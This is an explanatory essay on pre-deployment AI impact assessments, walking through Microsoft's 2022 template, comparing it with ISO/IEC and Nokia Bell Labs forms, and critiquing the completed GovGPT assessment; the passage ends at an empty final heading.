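# AI impact assessments before deployment: what they contain and whether anyone independent audits them

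## What an AI impact assessment is, and what it would mean to audit one

An AI impact assessment is a document, written before a system goes into use, that analyzes the system's likely effects on people and society and describes the safeguards its makers plan. Some companies write these assessments, and some governments require them. In an audit, someone who did not do the work uses evidence to check it against stated criteria. An impact assessment can go unaudited even when an auditor examines the AI product, because the auditor may not read the assessment.

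Suppose a software company is about to release a tool that ranks job applicants, so that an employer with 800 applications for one post can start with the top 30. The company's impact assessment would state what the tool is for (sorting applications for a first reading) and what it is not for (choosing whom to dismiss). It would describe the data behind the model, perhaps ten years of past hiring decisions, and the known faults in those data. It would list the countries and languages in which the tool works and the people it affects, primarily applicants but also recruiters. It would also describe the benefits, such as quicker replies for most applicants, and possible harms, such as ranking a well-qualified 55-year-old 400th every time. Finally, it would cover how the tool could fail, how a customer could misuse it (for example, by never reading past the top 30), and what the company will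 do about each problem.

These headings follow *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), a guidance standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) gives a shorter version of the usual contents: intended use and benefits, risks, and ways to reduce the risks. It also describes a use of AI by its purpose, the technical capability, the sector, the organisation that deploys the system and the people subject to it. If a university applies the same ranking model to student admissions, most of these five components change, and the old assessment no longer fits.

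### Where the idea comes from

Impact assessments were in use long before they were applied to AI. The US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 required federal agencies to write an environmental impact statement before going ahead with projects that could damage the environment. The law also covered private projects that needed federal money or a federal permit, so companies have been writing impact assessments for about as long as governments have (Selbst (2021), in *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*). The method later spread to privacy, human rights, data protection and police surveillance.

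In April 2018 the AI Now Institute, a research institute in New York, proposed applying environmental impact assessment to algorithms. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018) designed the proposal for public agencies, some of which were already using software to score defendants and teachers. They wrote that environmental impact statements had by no means solved environmental degradation, though agencies had become more sensitive to environmental values and the public was better informed.

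Under this plan, an agency would first publish its own definition of an "automated decision system", so the public could see which systems it was leaving out. Before committing to a system, the agency would disclose it, assess it for inaccuracy, bias and harm to affected communities, and explain how outside researchers would get access once the system was running, for example within six months. The public could comment, and anyone who thought the self-assessment inadequate could take the matter to an oversight body or a court. The agency would then renew the assessment on a schedule, such as every two years.

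The 2018 proposal already included a right to challenge the self-assessment and access for researchers to check the software. Reisman and colleagues thought the right of challenge was necessary because, without oversight, an assessment could become "a checkbox that agencies mark off and forget". Researchers would normally get access only after deployment, although they could ask for an earlier review during the comment period.

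None of these conditions apply to a company assessing its own commercial product unless a law or contract imposes them. Otherwise, the company need not hold a comment period or give researchers access. At Microsoft, for example, product teams fill in the impact assessment form internally.

### Risk assessments, evaluations and audits

ISO describes the subject of an impact assessment as the effects of AI systems on individuals, groups or society at large. People often use "impact assessment" and "risk assessment" interchangeably, but the two can cover different effects. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) define risk as the "effect of uncertainty", without specifying whose plans are affected. Companies often consider their own plans, so their risk assessments deal with lawsuits, fines, lost customers and bad press.

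The two kinds of assessment can reach different conclusions. The hiring tool might mark down anyone with a two-year gap in their employment, many of whom were caring for children or sick parents. If rejected applicants never learn why, few will sue, and the risk to the company is small, but the harm to applicants is as large as it would be if they all found out. The words "risks" and "mitigations" also appear in impact assessments, but a reader can usually tell the two apart by whose losses the author counts.

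A model evaluation measures how a model or system behaves under test. The company might feed the hiring tool pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name, and count how often the ranking changes. An impact assessment can cite the result as evidence, but the result doesn't show whether a rejected applicant can appeal or what employers will do with the scores. Evaluation is also the part of the work that has had the most attention. Bogucka and colleagues cite a large review of AI auditing tools, which found far more effort going into measuring technical performance than into discovering and explaining harms.

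An audit needs a criterion. ISO defines it as gathering objective evidence and judging how far something meets a set of requirements. *Impact Matters!* (Züger, State and Winter, 2026) takes a broader definition from earlier research, an independent assessment of "an identified audit target" against articulated expectations, with accountability as the aim. The name-swapping test is an evaluation when the developer's engineers run it to improve the tool. It becomes part of an audit when someone who did not build the tool runs the test and reports whether the tool stayed within a limit set beforehand.

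The auditor's relation to the company matters as well, and ISO distinguishes three cases:

- An internal (first-party) audit is one that the organisation conducts itself or that others conduct on its behalf. A consultant whom the company hires to carry out its internal audit is still doing a first-party audit.
- A customer (second-party) audit comes from a party with an interest in the organisation, such as a supermarket chain that wants to buy the hiring tool.
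- An independent (third-party) audit comes from a body outside both, such as a certification body or a regulator.

Internal auditors have full access and can find faults while engineers still have time to fix them. But Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) report in *Can AI be Auditable?* that outsiders do not regard internal audits as credible or independent, partly because organisations conduct them in such different ways and partly because they rarely share the results externally. A small organisation may also be unable to find an internal auditor who is fully independent of the activity under audit, according to the 2018 edition of ISO's auditing guidelines.

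Some outside audits are uninvited. Verma and colleagues count researchers and civil society groups among the external auditors, but their leading example is an investigation by journalists at the news organisation ProPublica. The journalists examined COMPAS, software that US courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend, and found it biased against defendants of colour. They tested the software's behaviour after courts had started using it. An audit this late can still lead to a correction, but the harm has had time to spread.

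### Three things an auditor may check

The definition that Züger and colleagues use includes the phrase "identified audit target." A company with a hiring tool has at least three possible targets, so if it says it has been audited, it could mean any of them.

| Target | The auditor's question | Where the auditor looks |
|---|---|---|
| The assessment | Is this particular document complete, accurate and supported by evidence? | The document, and the tests and records behind its claims |
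| The process | Does the company have a procedure for making assessments, and does it follow it? | Written procedures, approvals, a sample of files |
| The system | Does the tool itself behave acceptably? | The tool's rankings, on test applications or real ones |

Each of the three can pass an audit while the other two fail. Suppose an engineer wrote the hiring tool's assessment on her own initiative. She reported that the tool ranks applicants over 50 below younger people with the same experience, attached her test results, and stated that the planned safeguards would not close the gap. An auditor would have to pass the assessment, since it is complete and true. The process would fail because there was no procedure and nobody had assessed a dozen other products. The system would fail because it has the age gap she reported.

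Now suppose the company has a written procedure, trained staff and a committee that signs every form on time. Its process passes the audit. But the hiring team copied half its answers from an older product's form and claimed to have tested the tool across age groups when it had not. The tool still has the age gap. The process auditor may well miss all of this, because auditors have limited time and money and generally work from samples, which may not include the hiring tool's file. Even an auditor who opens the file may check only that someone completed and signed it.

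Or the tool may rank applicants fairly even though the company has no procedure and its only assessment is a half-empty form. An outside laboratory runs thousands of applications through the tool and finds that equally qualified people get equal rankings, whatever their age or sex. This is good news for applicants, but it covers only the rankings. Nobody has considered whether a rejected applicant can ask a human to review the decision, or whether an employer might use the scores next year to decide whom to lay off.

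Evidence about one target is therefore only weak evidence about another. A good procedure makes a good assessment more likely, and a good assessment should make a harmful release less likely, but someone has to check that each effect occurred. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI, is evidence about the process, while a laboratory's bias test is evidence about the system. A customer can't learn from either document whether anyone outside the company has compared the hiring tool's assessment with the facts.

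Of the things an auditor could examine, the assessment itself is the easiest to overlook. Züger and colleagues reproduce a taxonomy of five kinds of AI audit: checks of compliance with government policy, checks against ethical principles, tests of what an algorithm does with given inputs, tests of technical robustness, and reviews of data. None of the five is defined as an audit of impact assessments, although a compliance auditor could examine one where a policy requires it. ISO's guidance does separate the document from the procedure, with one chapter on setting up an assessment process and another on what to write in the assessment.

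### The author's interest in the release

The people who write an impact assessment usually want the product to be released. They may have spent a year on it, and the sales staff may already have promised it to customers. This can affect the assessment even if nobody lies, because the writers decide which groups of applicants to test, how hard to look for misuse, and when a safeguard is good enough. Someone who reads only the finished form cannot see how they made those choices. Recording a serious harm also creates a legal risk, since a claimant could later quote the document in court.

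Selbst gives impact assessments two goals: to make developers think about harms early enough to prevent them, and to leave a record that policymakers can learn from. In private companies, he expects the profit motive and the wish to avoid liability to weaken the first goal, at least in the short term, because companies have so much discretion over how they carry out an assessment. He still favours requiring assessments because the second goal can be met even if compliance is patchy.

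Selbst also answers the complaint about self-written assessments well, arguing that only the people who create a system have the information and expertise to assess it. Bogucka and colleagues likewise observe that an assessment's author must thoroughly understand the system from first idea to deployment, including its training data and algorithms. An outsider writing the hiring tool's assessment from scratch would spend weeks questioning the engineers who built it, and would depend on their answers.

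This is a strong argument about who should write the document, but a much weaker one against letting someone else check it. An auditor who reads that the tool treats age groups equally can ask for the test, look at the number of applicants in each group and run the test again. That takes skill and access, but not a year on the development team. Reisman and colleagues argued that many systems could be checked using inputs, outputs and simple information about the algorithm, without the source code, though they expected that researchers would often need training data or a record of past decisions. They also doubted that trade secrecy could reasonably cover a system's existence, its purpose or the results of an agency's impact assessment.

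Payment is a harder problem. In-house auditors may be swayed by their employers' incentives, while unpaid outsiders bear what Reisman and colleagues called an "unfunded tax". Paying outsiders does not necessarily fix this. Selbst warned that professional assessors would depend financially on the companies they assess and would win business by being known as friendly. He thought there were already signs of this in 2021, because some companies were using audits for public relations. Reisman and colleagues suggested using public money instead, either to pay outside auditors or to fund an independent oversight office similar to an inspector general.

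Insiders also know less than the reply suggests. They know the system, but an impact assessment is as much about the people it affects. The environmental impact assessment for a new highway in Corpus Christi, Texas, failed to predict that the road would further segregate a historically Black neighbourhood, and the residents won a multi-million-dollar settlement. An auditor who compared that assessment only with the planners' own evidence could have missed the same thing. This is a reason to take seriously another part of the 2018 proposal, which would let affected communities suggest the researchers and have a say in the questions they ask.

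## What the assessment form asks, part by part

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template* is probably the most detailed impact assessment form any company has published. It has 17 pages in five parts: system information, intended uses, adverse impact, data requirements and a summary of impact. Microsoft removed internal links and examples before releasing it in June 2022, so its teams worked from a slightly fuller version.

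Two companion documents explain what the fields are for. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Guide* (2022) has prompts and worked examples. Version 2 of the company's Responsible AI Standard, the rulebook for its product teams, sets out what a team must later do with most of the answers. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, lists the Standard as Microsoft (2024), but Microsoft dates this version to 2022.

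All three are now old. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) states that the company re-engineered the Standard over the previous year. The 2022 form still appears to be the latest public version, but Microsoft's teams may now be using a different one.

The hiring tool from the previous section can show what the answers might look like. Both the tool and its answers are fictional.

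### System information

A team starts by listing the product's name, the authors, the reviewers and the planned dates of seven stages, from planning to retirement. It then describes what it is building and why, the features, the countries and languages it will support, and how customers will run it. Microsoft tells teams to write for readers who know the basics of AI but nothing about this system. That also suits an outside auditor, although the company had internal reviewers in mind.

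The purpose field should cover how people do the job today. The hiring team might write that a recruiter with 800 applications reads them in order of arrival and stops around the 200th, so late applicants are never considered. An auditor could check this by asking a few employers.

The country and language fields affect which groups the team considers later. A team that plans to sell the hiring tool in India has to think about caste, which might never occur to a team that entered only Germany. If tests show that people cannot properly oversee the finished product, Microsoft requires the team to go back to the reviewers named on the form and agree on a plan for managing the gap.

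The last field in part one lists the system's intended uses. Each consists of a user, a task and a setting, such as a recruiter at a large company who sorts applications for a first reading. Microsoft suggests that the team write down every use it can think of, however outlandish, and then sort them into intended uses, unsupported uses and misuse. Unsupported uses are those the developers could foresee but did not design or test for. In the guide's example, a system predicts how long patients will stay in hospital. Allocating beds is an intended use. If an insurer refuses to pay for days beyond the prediction, that is an unsupported use. Hacking into the system to change nurses' shifts is misuse.

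Using the hiring tool to decide which employees to fire would be an unsupported use. An applicant who hides keywords in white text to rank higher would be misusing it.

This sorting determines how closely the team looks at each use. The team completes all of part two separately for each intended use but covers all the unsupported uses in one box. For platform technologies that customers can use in many settings, Microsoft lets the team list only "one or a few examples". That is tolerable for a speech-to-text service, but people use a general-purpose chatbot for everything from homework to medical advice, so a few examples leave out most of its uses.

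Microsoft also requires teams to tell customers what the intended uses are and what evidence supports each one. If the evidence for a use no longer supports it, the team must resolve the problem, discontinue the system, or remove the use from its customer materials and warn existing customers.

### Intended uses

Part two begins with fitness for purpose, meaning how the system will solve the problem it is being used for. One prompt in the guide concerns what the system's output is supposed to represent. Microsoft gives the example of software that sorts faces into smiling and not smiling, which is a poor measure of emotion because emotion is an internal state. The hiring tool has the same problem. Its scores are meant to represent suitability for the job, but because the model learned from ten years of hiring decisions, they estimate how much an applicant resembles the people recruiters chose.

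Microsoft accepts many kinds of evidence here, from experiments and focus groups to marketing reports. A marketing report can show that employers want the tool, but hardly that it picks good employees. The team later turns its answer into targets for performance and errors, called release criteria, and tests the system against them.

#### Who gains and who loses

Next comes a table of stakeholders, with a column for the benefits to each and a column for the harms. Microsoft calls it one of the most important elements of the assessment. The guide has ten prompts for finding stakeholders. Six concern people who deal with the system directly: users, the people whom it evaluates, those who oversee it, its owners, its builders and malicious actors. The other four concern communities, bystanders, people connected to other stakeholders (such as their families), and regulators and civil society groups.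 Teams should try to find at least one stakeholder per prompt. Part of the hiring tool's table might look like this:

| Stakeholder (invented example) | Potential benefits | Potential harms |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | Quicker replies | A well-qualified person ranks 400th and nobody reads her CV |
| Applicants with a career gap | None beyond quicker replies | The tool marks them down for two years of childcare |
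| Recruiters | Fewer CVs to read | They take the blame for rankings they cannot explain |
| Applicants' families | Earlier certainty about income | A longer spell without a wage |

How the team divides people into rows matters. In the hospital example, emergency and scheduled surgery patients get separate rows because the model predicts less accurately for emergencies and the staff are under more stress. The team leaves out past patients, reasoning that their training data are anonymous and that the system cannot affect them once it is running. By the same reasoning, the hiring team could leave out everyone whose old applications trained the model, though some might object.

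In a shorter set of questions, the team identifies the people to whom particular rules apply. These are the people who will oversee the system, those who will use its output to make decisions, those about whom they will decide, and anyone who might mistake the system for a human or its images for real ones. Microsoft requires the team to design the product so that overseers know when and how to override it, and to test a near-release version for this in realistic conditions. Both the decision-makers and the people they decide about must be able to interpret the output, so a rejected applicant should be able to make some sense of the ranking.

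#### The fairness goals

The team must then decide which of three fairness goals apply:

- **F1, quality of service**, applies when a system might work worse for some demographic groups and the developer could remedy this by building it differently. The hiring tool might misread CVs by people who write English as a second language.
- **F2, allocation of resources and opportunities**, applies when the output directly affects finance, education, employment, healthcare, housing, insurance or social welfare. The hiring tool plainly falls under it. Microsoft's own example is a CV scanner that favours men because it learned from past hiring.
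- **F3, minimization of stereotyping, demeaning and erasing outputs**, applies when the output describes or depicts people. A tool that only ranks applicants would probably escape it, but a version that writes a short summary of each applicant would not.

For each goal that applies, the team enters the stakeholders, the demographic groups it will prioritise and how the system might affect them. The team sets any numerical targets later, under the Standard. For F1, it sets a maximum performance gap between groups and any minimum level that all groups should reach. For F2, it sets a maximum difference between the rates at which groups receive the opportunity. F3 requires a plan for evaluation but no numerical target, and Microsoft acknowledges that methods for reducing these harms are less advanced.

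The F2 limit can be absolute or relative, and the choice can decide the result. Suppose 600 of the 800 applicants are under 50 and 200 are older, and the tool's top 30 includes 27 younger applicants and 3 older ones. The tool has picked 4.5% of the younger applicants and 1.5% of the older ones. The absolute difference is three percentage points, so a team that allows up to five points passes. In relative terms, an older applicant's chance of being picked is a third of a younger one's, so a team that requires every group to reach at least 80% of the highest rate fails. Under the Standard, the team chooses both the measure and the limit. An auditor should ask who chose them and whether they did so before seeing the results.

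A product that misses the target can still ship, but the team must reassess the design to shrink the gap, document any "justifiable factors" behind the remaining gap, and publish that gap for customers.

#### Four scales

Part two ends with four multiple-choice questions. The team marks one option on each.

| Scale | Range of options | Invented answer for the hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Technology readiness (5 options) | From basic research to a whole system already in use for all intended uses | First trial of the whole system in a real setting |
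| Task complexity (3) | From checking spelling to writing prose | Complex, since recruiters themselves disagree about applicants |
| Role of humans (5) | From people who only respond to alerts to a system that waits for a person's approval | Waits for approval |
| Deployment environment (3) | From a controlled research setting to a social media platform | Complex, since anyone can send a CV in any format |

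The third answer shows the weakness of marking only one option. A recruiter reads the top 30 applications and chooses among them, so for those applicants the tool waits for a person's approval. The other 770 applicants are rejected unless the recruiter happens to scroll down, which fits a different option, that the system proceeds unless someone intervenes. Both options are accurate, but the more reassuring one, human approval, covers less than 4% of the applicants.

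Microsoft wants these answers so that reviewers can see how far the team has tested the system and how people will interact with it. Unlike the Canadian government's questionnaire, the form does not convert the answers into a score. No requirement in the Standard refers to the scales, so a wrong mark could mislead a reviewer but would not change the team's formal obligations.

### Adverse impact

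In part three, the team has to think like a critic of its own product. Microsoft suggests taking a hacker's perspective, considering what a non-expert might wrongly assume, and imagining a very negative news story about the system.

The first fields cover restricted uses, which the law or company policy limits, and unsupported uses. Microsoft changes its list of restricted uses from time to time, so the team must recheck it at each review. Unsupported uses go into the documentation for customers. If the hiring team lists "choosing whom to dismiss" as an unsupported use, employers should eventually see a warning against it.

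The team then lists the system's known limitations and predictable failures, including false positives and false negatives. If the hiring tool puts an unsuitable person in the top 30, the employer wastes an interview but soon notices the mistake. Nobody notices when the tool ranks a suitable person 400th, because nobody reads that far down the list. A team that relied on customer complaints to find errors would therefore hear almost only about false positives.

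For each predictable failure that is likely to hurt someone, Microsoft requires the team to prevent the failure through the system's design where it can, and otherwise to build a fallback and estimate how long it would take to put into use. A fallback for the hiring tool could be as simple as a button that returns the applications to their original order. The team also needs a plan for failures it did not foresee, including how long it would take to withdraw the entire system.

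After a field on misuse come three yes-or-no questions about what Microsoft calls sensitive uses:

1. Could use or misuse of the system affect someone's legal status or rights, or their access to things such as credit, education, employment, healthcare or housing?
2. Could it result in significant physical or psychological injury to an individual?
3. Could it restrict, infringe or undermine someone's human rights?

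The hiring tool gets a "yes" on the first question, and a single "yes" means the team must report the system to Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, a central body that can impose extra requirements. Microsoft was still using nearly the same three criteria in 2026.

These are probably the most consequential questions in the form, and the product team answers them itself. Wrongly answering "yes" wastes some time, but the central office may never hear about a product if the team wrongly answers "no". Auditors would benefit from checking a sample of forms with three "no" answers.

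### Data requirements

Part four has two fields. The team first describes the data the system needs, given its intended uses, its stakeholders and the places where it will operate, then judges whether existing data sets are large enough and suitable. This order is sensible because a team that starts with the data it already has may conclude that those are the data it needs.

The hiring team might require past applications from every country on its list, with enough applicants over 50 to measure errors for them separately. It might then admit that its ten years of records come from three employers in one country and include almost no one over 60. Microsoft gives a similar example of a model of hospital stays that was trained on British data and needs retraining before hospitals elsewhere can use it.

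Under Microsoft's Standard, the team must choose methods for checking the data against these requirements, apply them to every data set and record the results. It must also check whether the groups it named under the fairness goals are present in the data, and collect more data where they are not. The impact assessment has no dedicated field for the results of these checks, so an auditor would need the separate records to find out whether the team got the data it said it needed.

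### Summary of impact and sign-off

In part five, the team gathers the harms, but not the benefits, from the earlier parts into one table. The second column lists the relevant goal from the Standard, and the third lists the team's initial ideas for mitigation.

Microsoft uses the hospital example to show how to fill in a row. Patients on low incomes may have a history of short stays because they could not afford longer ones. The model could therefore predict short stays for them even when they are seriously ill, and they might not get a bed for as long as they need. The corresponding goal is F2. In the third column, the team writes that it will evaluate the data and the system's performance for this group, and will reassess the design if it finds a disparity.

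That is a reasonable plan, but it has not yet protected the patient. The second column can easily make the harms look as if they have already been dealt with, because the guide supplies standard wording for each goal, which teams are supposed to copy and paste, and much of it begins "This harm is mitigated by". The third column is more useful to read. The hiring team's entry there should be specific, for example: "Compare shortlisting rates for applicants over and under 50 at five employers before the pilot; remove graduation year from the inputs if the gap exceeds our limit."

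The team then marks which of the Standard's 17 goals apply and explains why it ruled out any transparency or fairness goals. It must meet the requirements of every goal that applies. If it wrongly rules out the fairness goal F2, it will never set a limit on the difference between groups.

Finally, each reviewer signs and dates the form, adds comments, and confirms that the document "benefitted from collaborative work and different expertise within the team". At minimum, the PM (the product or program manager) should verify that the assessment is complete. The guide adds that the reviewers should have approved the document, and that some parts of the company may require more approvals. But the statement they sign is about how the team worked, and does not commit them to the answers being true, the evidence being adequate or the remaining harm being acceptable.

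Microsoft wants the first version of the assessment early, typically when the team is defining the product. Reviewers should approve it before development starts, when there is no system to test. The team must then update the assessment at least once a year, when it adds an intended use, and before each new release stage. A product on the market should therefore have an assessment that has been revised several times, and an auditor who gets only the first version will be reading about what the team intended to build.

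### How other forms compare

ISO's guidance standard on impact assessments, ISO/IEC 42005, covers many of the same topics as Microsoft's form. Its final draft, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system impact assessment* (2025), uses the terms "intended use", "restricted use" and "sensitive use" with meanings close to Microsoft's. The example template at the back also has headings for geographical area and languages, the complexity of the deployment environment, failures and foreseeable misuse. A company that had completed Microsoft's form could reuse most of it, but would have to add a good deal about algorithms and models, which Microsoft's form barely covers.

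The two differ more on when to write an assessment. Microsoft's 2022 rules required one for every AI system. ISO/IEC lets an organisation reserve full assessments for "high-risk" systems, perhaps using a shorter form to sort them, as long as it documents what counts as high-risk. That saves effort, but a company that defines high-risk narrowly can follow the guidance and assess very little. ISO/IEC is stricter about updates. It recommends considering reassessment when the data, the system's performance, the users, the law or the operating environment changes, and doing any reassessment before making the change that prompted it. If the hiring tool's owner retrained the model on new data in March, Microsoft's schedule might not require another look until the annual review.

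In *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template* (2024), Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues at Nokia Bell Labs designed a form together with the people who would fill it in. They held half-hour sessions with 14 practitioners and 6 compliance experts, and revised the template after each round until no new problems came up. The template has five sections: the system's use and components, risks, mitigations, benefits, and governance. Developers supply the content by responding to 32 short statements, which the researchers thought less daunting than a blank form.

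The sessions changed the template. One practitioner complained that an early version had nothing on how the team would find out whether the system worked once in use, so the researchers added a subsection for evaluation results at each stage. One compliance expert reported that her teams found it "too complicated and too remote" to think separately about risks to individuals, groups, organisations and society. The final template therefore groups risks by where they come from: the technology, people's interaction with it, or its wider effects on society. This is easier for engineers, but a list of technical risks can entirely omit people such as "applicants with a career gap". Microsoft's stakeholder table requires a team to give them their own row and say what happens to them.

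Bogucka and colleagues tested the template by using it to describe a real app that monitors employees' behaviour in meetings. Eight practitioners and five compliance experts compared the result with a generic report on the same app and rated the template-based report more complete and broader in scope. One practitioner said it had convinced them that the app was high-risk.

The ratings are weak evidence. Thirteen people took part, and the generic report left out the list of benefits by design, so it was bound to seem less complete. The paper presents the eight practitioners as newcomers, but its participant table gives them the same labels, ages and jobs as eight people who had helped design the template. This may be a clerical error. If it isn't, they were rating a report based on a template they had helped design. The study measured what readers thought of a report, and nobody checked whether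 the template had helped the team find harms it would otherwise have missed.

Other companies have published less. Bogucka and colleagues drew on an AI ethics impact assessment from Fujitsu, a Japanese technology company, and compared their own template with a risk profile from Credo AI, which sells AI governance software. They also looked at forms from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and from the US standards agency NIST with the nonprofit EqualAI. They describe Fujitsu's assessment, like Microsoft's, as a way to align a system with the organisation's own principles. Credo AI's risk profile is a proposed standard for disclosing risks before deployment. Their descriptions are too short to show which fields either company includes.

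They generally criticize the forms they compared for focusing heavily on risks, treating legal matters in separate sections, and using company-specific categories that make it hard to compare companies. The first criticism is only half fair to Microsoft, whose form has a column for benefits in the stakeholder table but leaves them out of the summary. The last is more serious for auditors, because if every company writes its own headings, an auditor has no common standard of completeness and falls back on checking whether the company filled in its own form.

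The length of an assessment is also a problem. Bogucka and colleagues later tested a one-page impact assessment card. They asked 235 developers, compliance experts and members of the public to write an email for or against a proposed AI system, using either the card or a full report. People with the card finished faster and wrote better emails. An auditor still needs the full document, but one page may be more useful to someone deciding whether to object to a system.

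### What the forms leave out

The three templates cover the same basics but differ on the harder questions. The table's ISO/IEC entries are based on the headings and opening chapters of the final draft, so the text under a heading may cover more.

| Field | Microsoft | ISO/IEC | Bogucka and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended uses, affected people, benefits, harms, misuse, data, safeguards | Yes | Yes | Yes |
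| Evaluation results | No field | No separate heading | Yes |
| Likelihood and severity of each harm | No field | A heading on impact scales | Yes |
| Environmental effects | No field | Named as a concern | Yes |
| Consultation of affected people | No field | Contact with "interested parties" | No section |
| Alternatives to using AI | Prompts in the guide | No separate heading | No section |
| Residual risk | Discussed, with no field | No separate heading | No section |
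| Rule for not releasing | No field | A heading on approval | No section |

Assessment templates often leave out environmental effects. Bogucka and colleagues cite a review of 38 impact assessment methods, which found that templates did not cover the full range of effects, including environmental, democratic and economic ones. ISO does mention environmental harm and unwanted workforce reductions in the introduction to its published standard. Adding a field for environmental effects would not be enough by itself, because developers often neglect the environmental part of model cards, which are short public descriptions of AI models, according to research that Bogucka and colleagues cite in their card study.

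The form also omits consultation, which is more surprising because so much of it is about other people. A Microsoft team can fill in ten rows of stakeholders without talking to any of them, and the form has no field for whom the team asked or what they said. Microsoft counts conversations with stakeholders and focus groups as evidence of fitness for purpose, and its Standard recommends, but does not require, working with members of the demographic groups at risk. ISO/IEC mentions labour representatives among the people who could contribute to an assessment. Including them would be a good start for a hiring tool, although unions mostly represent people who already have jobs rather than applicants.

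Few forms include probing questions about whether a team needs AI at all. Microsoft's comes closest, with prompts about why the system is better than other approaches and what evidence will show this. The hiring team had justified its tool partly on the grounds that recruiters never reach late applicants. Reading the applications in random order would give late applicants the same chance as everyone else, at no cost. The tool may still be worth building because it saves time, but then the team should give that as its justification.

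Residual risk is the risk that remains after the planned safeguards are in place. Microsoft tells teams to discuss unmitigated harms with colleagues and potential reviewers, but the summary table has no column for the outcome of that discussion, or for the harm left once a safeguard has worked as well as it can. The template by Bogucka and colleagues has space for the likelihood and level of each risk and for mitigations for each group of risks, but not for a second rating that accounts for those mitigations. So an approver has to estimate the remaining risk without help from the form. People who fill in the form and want the release are unlikely to volunteer an estimate. Bogucka and colleagues recommend bringing in independent experts and marginalised groups.

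None of the three templates has a field for the result that would stop a release. Microsoft's Standard comes closest, but it mostly requires more work on the product or its documentation. When a system misses its criteria for human oversight, Microsoft requires a plan for managing the shortfall until the team can fix it. When it misses its reliability criteria, the team must reassess the intended uses and update the documentation. For some sensitive uses that miss their criteria, the Office of Responsible AI reviews the results and decides how to proceed. The hiring tool would be held back for its age gap only if a reviewer judged the gap too large, because nothing in the form would stop its release.

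## A completed assessment, read against its own form

Completed impact assessments are rarely public, so outsiders mostly see blank forms. One exception is the *Responsible AI Impact Assessment for Project GovGPT*, which the project team wrote on Microsoft's 2022 template. GovGPT was a chatbot that answered small businesses' questions using text from about ten government websites. Callaghan Innovation, a New Zealand government agency that supported business innovation, worked on it with Microsoft in 2024.

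In September 2024 Andrew Lensen filed *GovGPT Project*, a request for the project's design documents, contracts and risk analyses under the Official Information Act, New Zealand's freedom of information law. In response, Callaghan Innovation released the assessment on 14 October with parts blacked out. Two days later it announced the chatbot's public launch in *GovGPT pilot available publicly for testing and validation* (2024).

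### Four ratings

Most options on the form's four multiple-choice scales come with an example, so a reader who has never used GovGPT can check the team's choices.

| Scale | The team's choice | Microsoft's example of that choice | Does it fit GovGPT? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task complexity | Moderately complex | Completing a word or phrase as someone types | No. Writing prose from a user's prompt is the example for "complex" |
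| Deployment environment | Simple | Software in a controlled research environment | No. GovGPT was going onto a public website |
| Role of humans | People respond to alerts but do not otherwise oversee the system | A keyword generator that alerts its operator to errors | Yes |
| Technology readiness | Evidence from similar uses shows that it is feasible | None | Probably |

The task rating is the clearest mistake in the document, because Microsoft's example of a complex task is almost a description of GovGPT. The environment rating is nearly as hard to defend. A "simple" environment has limited inputs and few surprises, but anyone in New Zealand could type anything into GovGPT in any major language, and the team expected some people to try to break it. The team may have been thinking only of the websites, which were a fixed set.

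The readiness rating is easier to accept. Callaghan Innovation (2024) told its minister that GovGPT relied on "bleeding edge" functions and was not yet fully stable, but the team had claimed little readiness, choosing the second-lowest of five levels.

### Three times "no"

The team answered "no" to all three of Microsoft's questions about sensitive uses. The first covers anything that could affect a person's access to social welfare benefits. Yet one of the ready-made questions on GovGPT's opening page was "what benefits am I entitled to as a business owner?" GovGPT's sources also included a web page by Work and Income, the country's benefits agency, on starting a business.

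Elsewhere in the form, the team explained that GovGPT does not allocate resources or advise on their allocation. That is a good reason to rule out fairness goal F2, which applies only to systems that directly affect who gets what. But the sensitive-use question is broader, and "yes" would have been the safer answer to it. The team had warned that GovGPT's answers could be incorrect, and a woman who is wrongly told that she doesn't qualify for a payment may never apply.

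The second question concerns serious physical or psychological injury. In the *GovGPT FAQs*, the agency explained that it had programmed the chatbot to direct people to 111, the emergency number, or to Lifeline, a crisis helpline, if they raised themes such as violence or harm. The assessment mentions neither this safeguard nor the risk to distressed users that it was evidently meant to address.

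The template includes no equivalent of Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI for organisations that borrow it, so it is unclear who would have reviewed GovGPT if the team had answered "yes".

### Answers that contradict each other

The team's answers on two of Microsoft's transparency goals in part two of the form contradict its answers in part five. Goal T1 applies when people will use a system's output to make decisions. In part two the team filled in the T1 table, noting that users might act on what GovGPT told them in decisions about themselves, their families and their businesses. In part five it ruled T1 out because the output was not advice and nobody should base a decision on it alone. But T1 depends on how people will use the output, and a business owner who asks which grants she can get is presumably deciding whether to apply for one.

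Goal T3 requires disclosure when people might mistake a system for a human or its output for authentic media. The team marked it "N/A" in part two, reasoning that GovGPT was obviously an AI system and would have no audio, video or images, but marked it "yes" in part five. Following an unnecessary goal does little harm, but the reason given in part two conflicts with the team's own list of features for the upcoming release, a few pages earlier, which included spoken English.

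The project's design document, *GovGPT Lightweight Solution Design* (2024), probably explains this. The team had dropped voice for lack of time and suitable tools, so it may have corrected one answer but missed the others.

The entry on fairness between language groups begins with an unfilled placeholder, "The tool provides the following languages - [INSERT]". The team then wrote that non-English speakers would get the same quality of service where possible, but it had acknowledged in part one that GovGPT performed worse in languages with fewer speakers or less data. Goal F1 requires the team to set a limit on that gap, which it could hardly do without a list of languages.

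The team listed only one harm in its part five summary, "Outputs containing biased information". It left out the false answers it had predicted under failures, and the harmful or defamatory text that it thought users might trick GovGPT into writing. Its remedy for bias was to adjust the chatbot's instructions over time and, ultimately, to improve the source websites, most of which belonged to other agencies.

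The signature row is blank, although the first page names two reviewers, and the "last updated" field is also blank. Approval was due before development, which the team had scheduled for August 2024. In September, the agency was citing the assessment in its FAQs as a step it had taken to ensure "responsible development and governance".

### What the agency withheld

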